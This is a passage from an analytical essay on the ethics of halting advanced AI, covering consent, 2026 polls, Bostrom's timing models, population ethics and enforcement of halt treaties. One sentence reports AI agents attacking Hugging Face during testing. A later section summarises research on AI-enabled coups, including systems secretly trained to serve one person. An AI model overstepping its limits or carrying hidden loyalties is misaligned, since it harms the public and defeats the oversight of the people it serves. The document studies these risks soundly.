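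That sick person's case is the best reason to doubt that consent favours a halt. Someone with a fatal illness that AI could cure has not agreed to a ban either, and may die because of it. A defender of the consent argument can answer that a ban leaves the patient facing an existing danger, while a developer creates a new one, and many people think killing is morally very different from failing to save. The patient could also take an experimental drug without endangering anyone else, whereas building superintelligence to find a cure would put everyone at risk. But for someone who judges actions only by their results, a preventable death is just as bad whatever causes it.

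A more practical version of the argument requires collective consent, through elections, legislatures or a treaty. People who lost the vote would still face the risk, as they do with decisions about war or nuclear power, but they would have had a say. A company could not decide alone, and the terms of a halt would need collective consent too. This requirement sets no maximum risk, since voters could knowingly choose a dangerous plan.

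### What surveys show

Recent surveys give some idea of what voters might choose, although they mostly measure how likely or worrying people think a catastrophe is, not how much risk they would accept. Many followed a burst of publicity in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people learning that researchers put the risk at 10%, 20% or more.

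An online poll that Public First ran in the United States for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 came closest to asking how much risk is acceptable. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported it in Chinese in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). 43% said it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries if necessary to make AI safer, while 37% were willing to accept risks to keep the lead. When asked about pausing, 48% agreed that companies should stop developing more advanced systems because today's are advanced enough, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits.

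The same poll found that 17% of respondents thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46% considered the risk large or moderate. These answers make the trade-off hard to interpret. A person who wants to pause may accept a risk of up to 1% and believe the actual risk is 5%, or accept up to 30% and believe it is 50%.

Other American polls show widespread worry and support for caution, but they have the same limitation:

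- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

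Jain's title suggests that a quarter of voters would tolerate a very high risk. It seems more likely that many of them did not mean their answer literally, or thought they could do nothing about the risk. Either way, a poll that asked these people for an acceptable probability of extinction might not give governments reliable figures.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is almost exactly Jones's cutoff for fast growth when γ is 2. The mean is well above that cutoff but well below the 29% cutoff for AI that halves mortality, so whether Jones's planner would accept the mean risk depends on how much AI is expected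 to reduce mortality.

Kestin and Soares asked nearly the same question of people who attended a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026, but added the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. These people had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks, but the change shows how much a single talk can move such estimates. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it.

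By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). If their typical estimate of the risk were still 5%, many of them would have to set fairly low cutoffs for acceptable risk or think that slowing down sacrifices little. But their estimates may well have risen since 2023, in which case their values need not be especially cautious.

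There is better evidence that attitudes to risk matter at all. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point went with about 0.2 points more agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence," so the most and least cautious people differed by about two points on the agreement scale. Some of this difference may come from beliefs about AI, since people who like taking risks may also think it is less dangerous.

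To measure a risk cutoff, a pollster would have to describe the benefits of AI, state a probability of extinction, and vary it until people changed their answer. The pollster would also have to say whether the alternative was a short delay or a permanent ban, because a majority in favour of slowing down could include many people like Ben, who, if the risk were low, would reject a ban but accept a delay that sacrificed little.

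## People alive now and generations to come

Pollsters can only ask living people how much risk they would accept. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes it worse. Nick Bostrom explored what follows from each answer in papers published in 2003 and 2026. The papers reach very different conclusions about how long humanity should wait for advanced technology, mainly because only one counts people who might be born later.

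### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, mostly takes the impersonal view. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars, and supposes that each could support ten billion people. If so, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last T years, all equally good, a delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of its value. Lowering the risk of extinction by Δp saves a fraction Δp. The delay is therefore worthwhile when

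D < Δp × T

If T is a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

By the same reasoning, a thirty-year halt would be justified if it lowered existential risk by more than three in 100 million. Almost any halt that made AI safer would meet that threshold, even though nearly two billion people would die during those thirty years at today's rate. But a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe if humanity can't reach the stars without superintelligence. A lasting world dictatorship that grew out of enforcing a halt would also be one. Someone who takes the impersonal view can mostly ignore the harm from waiting, but still has to work out which plan is safest.

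The argument also depends on valuing distant years about as much as near ones. Bostrom says it holds with some discounting, but it fails at a steady rate of even 1% a year. At that rate, a thirty-year delay loses about 26% of the value of everything that comes after it. If the initial risk was only 20%, no halt of that length could be worth it.

### Launching now or never

In 2003, Bostrom noted that someone who counted only existing people would care much more about speed, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) develops this person-affecting case. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

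His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 the chance after a successful launch. If these chances stay constant, the person can expect to live another 1/m0 or 1/m1 years. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case, and x the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Never launching gives each person q0/m0 on average, and launching gives (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better when

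x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that chance for life could expect about 1,400 more years. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep people's risk of death that low by reversing ageing. He also works through a case in which it adds only 20 years.

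| Years left without superintelligence | Years left with it | Highest acceptable risk, same quality of life | Highest acceptable risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

Even 20 extra years would justify a higher risk than Ben's 30% cutoff. But the rule assumes that the only alternative is to give up superintelligence forever, so it doesn't help anyone considering a temporary halt decide how long to wait.

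### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom's second model lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Suppose the risk starts at p0 and falls continuously at a rate r. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. Existing people should then launch at once if the risk is 5%, wait eight months if it is 20%, and wait 9.4 years if it is 50%.

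As safety research gets faster, the best wait before launching advanced AI can first lengthen and then shorten. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because waiting gains too little. They should wait 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year, because the safety work is finished sooner.

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

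| | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Some aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because centuries of extra life count for less, while the next few decades keep most of their value. A better life after the launch shortens it, since each year of waiting is then spent in worse conditions. Risk aversion lengthens it again, but Bostrom assumes only a mild amount. He takes it from studies of how people value longer lives, and someone with that attitude would accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for doubling their remaining years, a gamble many people would surely refuse. Even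 with this adjustment, people who started at a risk of 50% or 80% would launch once it had fallen to about 21%.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which matches an average of 40 years left to live, but the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.75% of those alive. His rate therefore puts too many of the deaths in the first few years. At the actual rate, p* falls from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, existing people should then wait around ten years instead of eight months.

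*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. It replaces the death rate with the yearly chance that humanity dies out from a cause other than AI, set at 0.1% in one example. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait 29 years, until the risk reaches about 1%. An individual's yearly chance of dying is probably far higher than humanity's chance of dying out, and this gap accounts for much of the practical difference between the two moral views.

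When the risk is high, the two views can still support the same plan. Kokotajlo puts the risk at 15% under Plan A and 50% for building now. With those figures, Bostrom's assumptions give existing people an average of 700 more years from an immediate launch and about 936 from Plan A, despite its ten-year delay. Someone who cared only about people alive today could therefore support Plan A if they shared Kokotajlo's forecast.

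### Build quickly, then pause

Bostrom concludes that developers should build a sufficiently advanced system quickly, then pause before deploying it at full scale, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once the system exists, because researchers can test it and use it to help with their work. Progress should then slow as they solve the easier problems.

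In one version of this model, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months) after the system is ready, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that. If the system were ready today, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%. Each of these pauses ends when Bostrom assumes that progress slows down. He gives plausible reasons for this pattern but no measurements, so no one can use the model to determine how long a real pause should last.

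He also considers a system that would normally take five years to build, with the risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, he calculates that developers should build the system immediately if they can, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

This advice assumes that nothing can go badly wrong before the launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a much more capable system might cause a catastrophe while researchers were still studying it. If so, building it early would also bring that danger sooner. Plan A also puts its main pause late, but it slows development before then.

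Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move the work into secret military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He is most comfortable with a leading company pausing to do safety work, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the lead over rivals is only a few months, so even his 1.3-year pause would probably need an agreement between companies or governments.

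All these results assume a single moral viewpoint, the person-affecting stance. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work and writes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but he thinks it might form part of a more plausible view and that its implications are worth knowing.

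### The old, the sick and the poor

Even if only people alive now count, their interests differ. Suppose the risk from launching advanced AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who can expect ten more years of life should want a launch in about four months, while someone who can expect sixty should want to wait about thirteen years. By then, the first person would have a 28% chance of still being alive. The real conflict is sharper than this example suggests, because young people's chance of dying in the next few years is far below their lifetime average.

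Sick people are in a similar position to the old. Poor people may have less to lose and more to gain. If superintelligence adds a modest 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk is 33% for someone whose quality of life stays the same, but 93% for someone whose life becomes ten times as good. This assumes that poor people would receive the benefits. Some critics fear that a few powerful people would control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models leave out this outcome, which might be worse than death. A poor person who expected it would have good reason to oppose an early launch.

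People also care about each other, so their preferences may not follow their own interests. A grandmother might want to wait for her grandson's sake, while he might want to hurry for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He also mentions that one age group could prevail unintentionally, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always have reason to wait a few more decades, and their successors may decide the same.

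Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching advanced AI earlier, because the old and sick can't wait for better odds of success and the poor would gain most from it. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but they have fewer years left to live.

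The result depends on who counts as badly off. If people with few years left do, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. On another view, a person who reaches 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer, so the young have the stronger claim and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but little evidence of how much anyone would value living past 800.

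Bostrom identifies the worst off by how people's lives would go without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead look at how lives actually turn out. If the launch failed, a child who died at five would be among the worst off. This prioritarian would give such deaths extra weight, which is a reason to wait.

### Objections to the calculation

One reader of the paper proposed a deal that is equivalent, in Bostrom's first model, to accepting a 97% risk of extinction. Someone kills 97% of people today, and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from the 40 years that people can expect now to 42 (3% of 1,400). Almost everyone would find this monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to a 97% risk of extinction, because it leaves survivors.

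Bostrom replied that the first model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. His first point is fair. The distinction between killing and allowing may help defend a government that decides not to intervene, but it is a much weaker defense for the company that builds the system. The reader also pointed out that the later models have the same problem at lower risks.

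Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the models leave out much of what people want. Parents want their children to have happy lives, and many people don't want the world to end. Bostrom's claim that family feeling roughly cancels out covers only living relatives, so it doesn't account for a woman's concern for the grandchildren she hopes to have one day.

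Häggström makes a similar complaint, much more angrily, in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He calls Bostrom's statement that his paper considers only existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom encourage recklessness without defending it.

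Häggström goes too far when he calls the results policy recommendations, because Bostrom explicitly says they are not. But Häggström has a point about the presentation. Bostrom writes in his conclusion that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. Other people's descendants do not depend on a heart operation, so the analogy holds only if later generations don't count, and Bostrom does not say so there.

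Other readers asked about extending life without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough in longevity medicine could change the answer considerably. He writes that it might make sense to wait fifty years for safer AI if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years. In his model, if the system is ready today and the starting risk is 50%, cutting the death rate in advance to that of healthy young adults lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate as well, the best pause is 14.9 years.

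But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In the discussion, he says progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The likelihood matters a great deal when choosing between plans. Plan A would allow very capable AI for years before superintelligence, and the MIRI draft would allow narrow medical systems. If these systems could cure most diseases, far fewer people would die during a delay, and even someone who counted only existing people could accept a long one.

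### Do possible people count?

Jan Narveson gave person-affecting views their best-known slogan in 1973, when he wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child wrong no one, because the child never exists. Likewise, human extinction would not wrong the people who would otherwise have been born.

This view also prevents the interests of possible future people from overriding those of people alive now. The figures in *Astronomical Waste* imply that a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify almost any sacrifice by the eight billion people alive today. Derek Parfit described a related problem, which he called the repugnant conclusion, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If more total wellbeing is always better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion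 people with wonderful lives. This is a serious objection to simply adding up wellbeing, but someone can think extinction would waste a good future without thinking that more people are always better.

Parfit also gave the most famous argument on the other side, the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them. A thirty-year halt would change people's jobs, where they live and whom they meet, so after a few generations the world would contain entirely different people than it would have without the halt. If a plan can wrong only people who would exist anyway, then a plan that leaves the people of 2400 with a poisoned planet wrongs nobody, provided their lives are still worth living, which is a conclusion most people can't accept.

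Defenders of the person-affecting view can revise it so that any people who will exist count, whoever they turn out to be. This gives the living a reason to leave a good world behind, but no reason to make sure that anyone is there to enjoy it. One critic of Bostrom's paper asks how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing would be lost. A defender can answer that living people want children and want their work to outlast them, so they could not all be happy. That is a good answer, but it relies on the preferences that Kulveit says Bostrom left out.

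The same critic points out that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. Suppose people in the Middle Ages had been offered a 10% chance of living 1,400 more years and a 90% chance of extinction. The offer would have raised their average remaining life from perhaps 40 years to 140, so by Bostrom's first rule they should have accepted. If they had, probably nobody alive today would have been born.

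Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to create a child who will know only pain, even though that child doesn't exist yet. If possible bad lives count against a choice, it is hard to explain why possible good lives don't count in its favour. Some philosophers accept the difference as a basic moral fact, but they then have to explain why an empty future would not be better than one with billions of happy people and a single miserable one.

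In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome discusses a consistency problem he found in the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a couple could have a daughter with a good life, the same daughter with an even better life, or no child. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", each of the daughter's possible lives is exactly as good as no child. The two lives must then be equally good, but one is clearly better for her. Defenders of the view can avoid the contradiction by saying that having a child and not having one can't be ranked, but this makes it hard to say whether extinction would be better, worse or neither.

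These arguments make it hard to believe that later generations count for nothing, but the repugnant conclusion and the way possible people would outweigh the living are good reasons not to count every possible life in full. Giving possible people a small weight is not a compromise, because the supercluster might hold 10^23 people per century. Even if each counted a billionth as much as a living person, together they would outweigh everyone alive by more than 10,000 to one.

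A more workable compromise limits how much living people have to give up. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's basic timing model, assuming that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Existing people would still live about 1,008 more years on average, and the risk at launch would be around 6%. If people would sacrifice half their life expectancy, the best wait was at least 28 years in every case the commenter tried.

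## How much liberty may be given up to prevent catastrophe

Besides making living people wait years, a halt would take away some of their freedom. How much freedom they lose, and who loses it, depends on how governments enforce the agreement. The MIRI draft and Plan A both start enforcement with AI chips, because developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model and only a few factories can make them. The plans differ most over research. The MIRI draft would forbid some research that Plan A would require to be made public.

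### What enforcement would require

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Who loses which freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Governments register every cluster of more than 16 top-grade chips within 120 days | Chip factories and their customers register, and customers need permission to resell | Owners can no longer buy, move or sell chips privately |
| Data centres | Inspectors and cameras on site, possibly with remote shut-off | Foreign auditors on site, and eventually software that lets either government stop the chips | Operators lose control of their property, and users may lose privacy |
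| Open models | People keep existing ones but may not train them much further | Companies release no new ones after 2030 | Users can't run the newest AI on machines they control |
| Research | Governments ban work towards more capable general AI, including teaching and publishing it | Companies publish their research, and regulators ban dangerous methods | Researchers lose freedom of inquiry, and companies lose trade secrets |
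| Other countries | Those that refuse get no chips, then face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes | Those that join get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but barely a vote | Their citizens lose their say over rules that bind them |

The chip rules would directly affect few people. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so Scher and colleagues expect hardly any individuals to own that many. Owners would keep their chips, but some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

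AI developers would lose much more independence. Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to submit its code, open its training data to inspection, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A company in Brazil would need both approvals to train a model far smaller than today's best, unless an exemption applied, such as the one for medical technology.

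The restrictions on researchers are the most severe. Under the MIRI draft, governments would punish people for prohibited research, interview those who used to do it, and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. As a precedent for the restrictions, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret by default, even when a private citizen discovers it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. It might have done so after the government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

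This research ban would also protect everyone else's privacy, because without it governments would eventually have to watch home computers, a step Scher and colleagues call "certainly not morally desirable". Several thousand specialists would give up some freedom of speech so that billions of people could keep their laptops private. That seems a reasonable exchange if the ban works. But Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite the ban, and the head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits for thirty days without prior approval from the United States and China.

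The harshest terms apply to countries that never signed. Any member could attack a non-member's AI facilities if there were credible evidence that the non-member was trying to build superintelligence. The attacker would have to explain the attack publicly and could not annex territory or replace the government. The executive council would then review whether the attack was necessary. Since the council acts only by consensus, the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against their own strikes.

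### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom made the general argument for powers of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided black balls mainly through luck. For example, nuclear weapons happened to need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass, a few murderous people could have destroyed city after city.

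His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He describes that condition by three features:

- governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems;
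- people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

Stronger policing would stop a lone killer and stronger global governance would stop an arms race between two governments, but neither measure alone would stop both. Bostrom's most extreme illustration of policing is a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Software would watch the recordings and alert an officer when someone seemed to be making a weapon.

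AI does not yet require surveillance on this scale. As long as training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, only a few companies and governments pose the danger, and inspectors can monitor data centres without monitoring everyone. If people could one day train a superintelligence at home, AI would be much more like the easy bomb. Someone who accepts Bostrom's hypothesis and dislikes surveillance therefore has a reason to support an early halt, while narrow monitoring is still enough.

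Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true. He says that, if true, it would give people some reason to favour better surveillance and global governance, but he leaves open whether these would be desirable overall. He also warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", the risk created by building a system that could control everybody, even if nobody intends to use it that way.

### Tyranny that never ends

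The economist Bryan Caplan studied that risk in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last. Hitler's fell after twelve years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks such governments have two main weaknesses. New leaders may not share the old leader's convictions, and people can see that life is better in freer countries. Technology might remove the first weakness, for example by greatly extending a dictator's life or helping him detect disloyal officials. A world government would remove the second, because no freer country would exist.

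Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admitted that these figures were guesswork, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thought the risk depended on keeping countries separate.

The MIRI draft would leave countries with their own laws and armies, and member countries would offer asylum to people who reported violations. This would preserve much of the protection Caplan valued. But two governments would jointly control the most important technology in the world and could punish anyone who developed it without them. If those governments came to care more about staying in power than about AI safety, other countries would have little leverage over them.

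Advanced AI could itself make tyranny last. Tom Davidson told 80,000 Hours that educated, free citizens gave industrial countries an advantage, which helped democracy spread. AI could reverse this by doing the work that governments now need people for. A dictator could also leave power to AI systems that would keep pursuing his goals indefinitely. Scher and colleagues include the risk of tyranny in their case for a halt. Without a halt, they expect that between one and ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it.

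A halt would delay the development of AI that would make tyranny much easier to sustain. But it would not remove existing AI, which is probably good enough to search millions of messages for signs of dissent.

### The dispute over chip regulation

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander replies to critics who had called Plan A a "global panopticon". He distinguishes what a regulation directly restricts from the damage its enforcement can do. For example, the American ban on cocaine stops people from buying it, but it also led to unannounced police raids and helped create drug cartels.

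Alexander expects Plan A's chip rules to add little expense and take away little liberty. They might raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. He compares their enforcement to that of the rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and record their sales, and most people who have nothing to do with Xanax never notice. He estimates that chip companies would go from about as regulated as the average American industry to more regulated than 95% of industries.

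Plan A would leave ordinary laptops and phones mostly unrestricted, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world, which nobody could arrange in secret. If the production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments might temporarily tax them or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander accepts that this possible tax, the stricter regulation and the ban on new open models are real losses of freedom. He adds that in January the Trump administration quietly required chipmakers to check who their customers were and how well those customers guarded their chips, and that he saw none of Plan A's critics object.

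Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan does not explain how they would settle disputes before that point. In the scenario, a training method is banned when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic asks whether this would mean regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and sees no reason to expect governments to make wise decisions this way.

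One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thinks that even without one, openness about research and the threat of retaliation would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but a president would probably want to know how disputes would end before making the American economy vulnerable to China. Under the MIRI draft, which is more specific, an accused country must respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and the executive council can then order an inspection. But because the council needs consensus, the United States and China would still have to bargain over a serious dispute between them.

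The critic's other objection concerns privacy. Plan A would give governments physical access to the data passing through almost all AI chips, at a time when its authors expect AI to run most of the economy. Businesses would use AI to design products, and candidates to plan election campaigns. Some consumers could use AI services that keep no record of their conversations. But the strictest form of this protection would cover at most 100,000 top-grade chips' worth of computing, while up to 100 billion chips' worth would lack it.

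The plan's author answered that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did. The ban on open models is the most disputed restriction on users, but the author said Plan A would still work reasonably well without it and with far more private computing. The author conceded that dropping the ban would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, but said defences might be good enough by then.

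In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project also answers Krier's fears about state power by comparing the plan with the present. It says the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that the proposed monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see it too. But a commenter on the earlier critique pointed out that the government normally needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing before it can demand stored conversations. Direct access to the hardware would make that rule easier to break.

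Better technology could restore part of the obstacle. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which data centres keep their customers' data and send inspectors only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Inspectors can later demand a random sample, which a secure computer checks without revealing the rest. This would protect privacy much better than letting inspectors read everything, as long as governments kept to it.

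The main factual disagreement is whether they would. Another commenter argued that for any plan that controls AI and also limits the power of governments, there is a similar plan without those limits, which the governments in charge would prefer. Alexander similarly worries that a less idealistic government might ban open models but drop the requirement that companies publish their research, which is meant to spread power. That possibility weakens his comparison with Xanax, because the medicine rules would not become a means of controlling the population under a worse government.

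Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no monitoring system removes the need for trust, since each country must still rely on inspectors, on the other side's initial count of its own chips, and on whoever settles disputes. He cites Plan A's own estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. That risk of collapse makes the agreement less likely to become a permanent tyranny, but governments could keep the monitoring equipment after the agreement ended.

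The disagreement is also about values. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. On this view, a government that could read everyone's conversations with AI would already have taken away some freedom, and evidence that it behaved well would not fully answer the critic. Someone who thinks freedom is lost only when a government interferes can agree with Alexander that most people would lose very little.

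### How racing concentrates power

Racing to build advanced AI first also threatens liberty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Aschenbrenner's point about obedient robots applies here too, since plotters would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup more likely:

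- **Singular loyalty:** A president or general openly builds AI systems that obey only him, and uses them to replace people who might have refused an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty:** Someone at an AI company trains its systems to serve that person while they appear to serve everyone. The army and the government then adopt those systems.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

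A full-speed race makes all three more likely. Companies and governments hide their best systems from rivals, and therefore also from legislators and the public. Armed forces have a reason to adopt AI before anyone has checked it for hidden loyalties. If the United States gained a lead in AI large enough to overpower China, whoever controlled that AI might also be able to overpower Congress.

The forecasts are uncertain but high enough to matter. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports an estimated chance of about 10% that someone will seize power in this way over the next thirty years. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) suggests the danger may be comparable in importance to misaligned AI.

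Amodei's race with limits would reduce some of these risks. Its outside evaluators, for example, could look for secret loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors recommend similar safeguards, including AI systems that refuse to help with a coup and armed forces that buy AI from several suppliers. But Amodei's chip controls would require governments to know who buys chips and where the chips go, so supporters of his plan can't object in principle to tracking chips, though they can object to Chinese inspectors or a ban on research.

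A diffusion plan needs the least enforcement and spreads power most widely. Someone who puts liberty first may therefore prefer it, provided society can recover from whatever people do with the technology.

### Three ways of weighing liberty

Suppose a government must choose between two plans. Halting AI brings a 5% chance of lasting tyranny and no chance of extinction. Building superintelligence brings a 10% chance of extinction and, we assume for now, no chance of tyranny. If neither disaster happens, the two futures are equally good, except that people lose some ordinary freedoms during the halt. Which plan is better depends on what kind of value liberty has.

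**Liberty as one good among others.** Here people can trade liberty against safety, health or money. Let E be how bad extinction is, T how bad lasting tyranny is, and C how bad it is to lose the ordinary freedoms. The halt is better when

0.05 × T + C < 0.10 × E

If tyranny and extinction are equally bad, the halt is worthwhile as long as the ordinary freedoms it takes away matter less than 5% as much as avoiding extinction. Restrictions on chip owners and several thousand researchers would surely fall below that threshold. If the lost freedoms matter close to zero by comparison, building is better only when tyranny is more than twice as bad as extinction.

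Whether tyranny could be twice as bad as extinction depends partly on whose lives count. On the impersonal view, extinction replaces a good future with an empty one, so tyranny would be twice as bad only if the average life under it were as bad as a free life is good. Some dictatorships have made life that bad for their prisoners, but probably not for most of their subjects.

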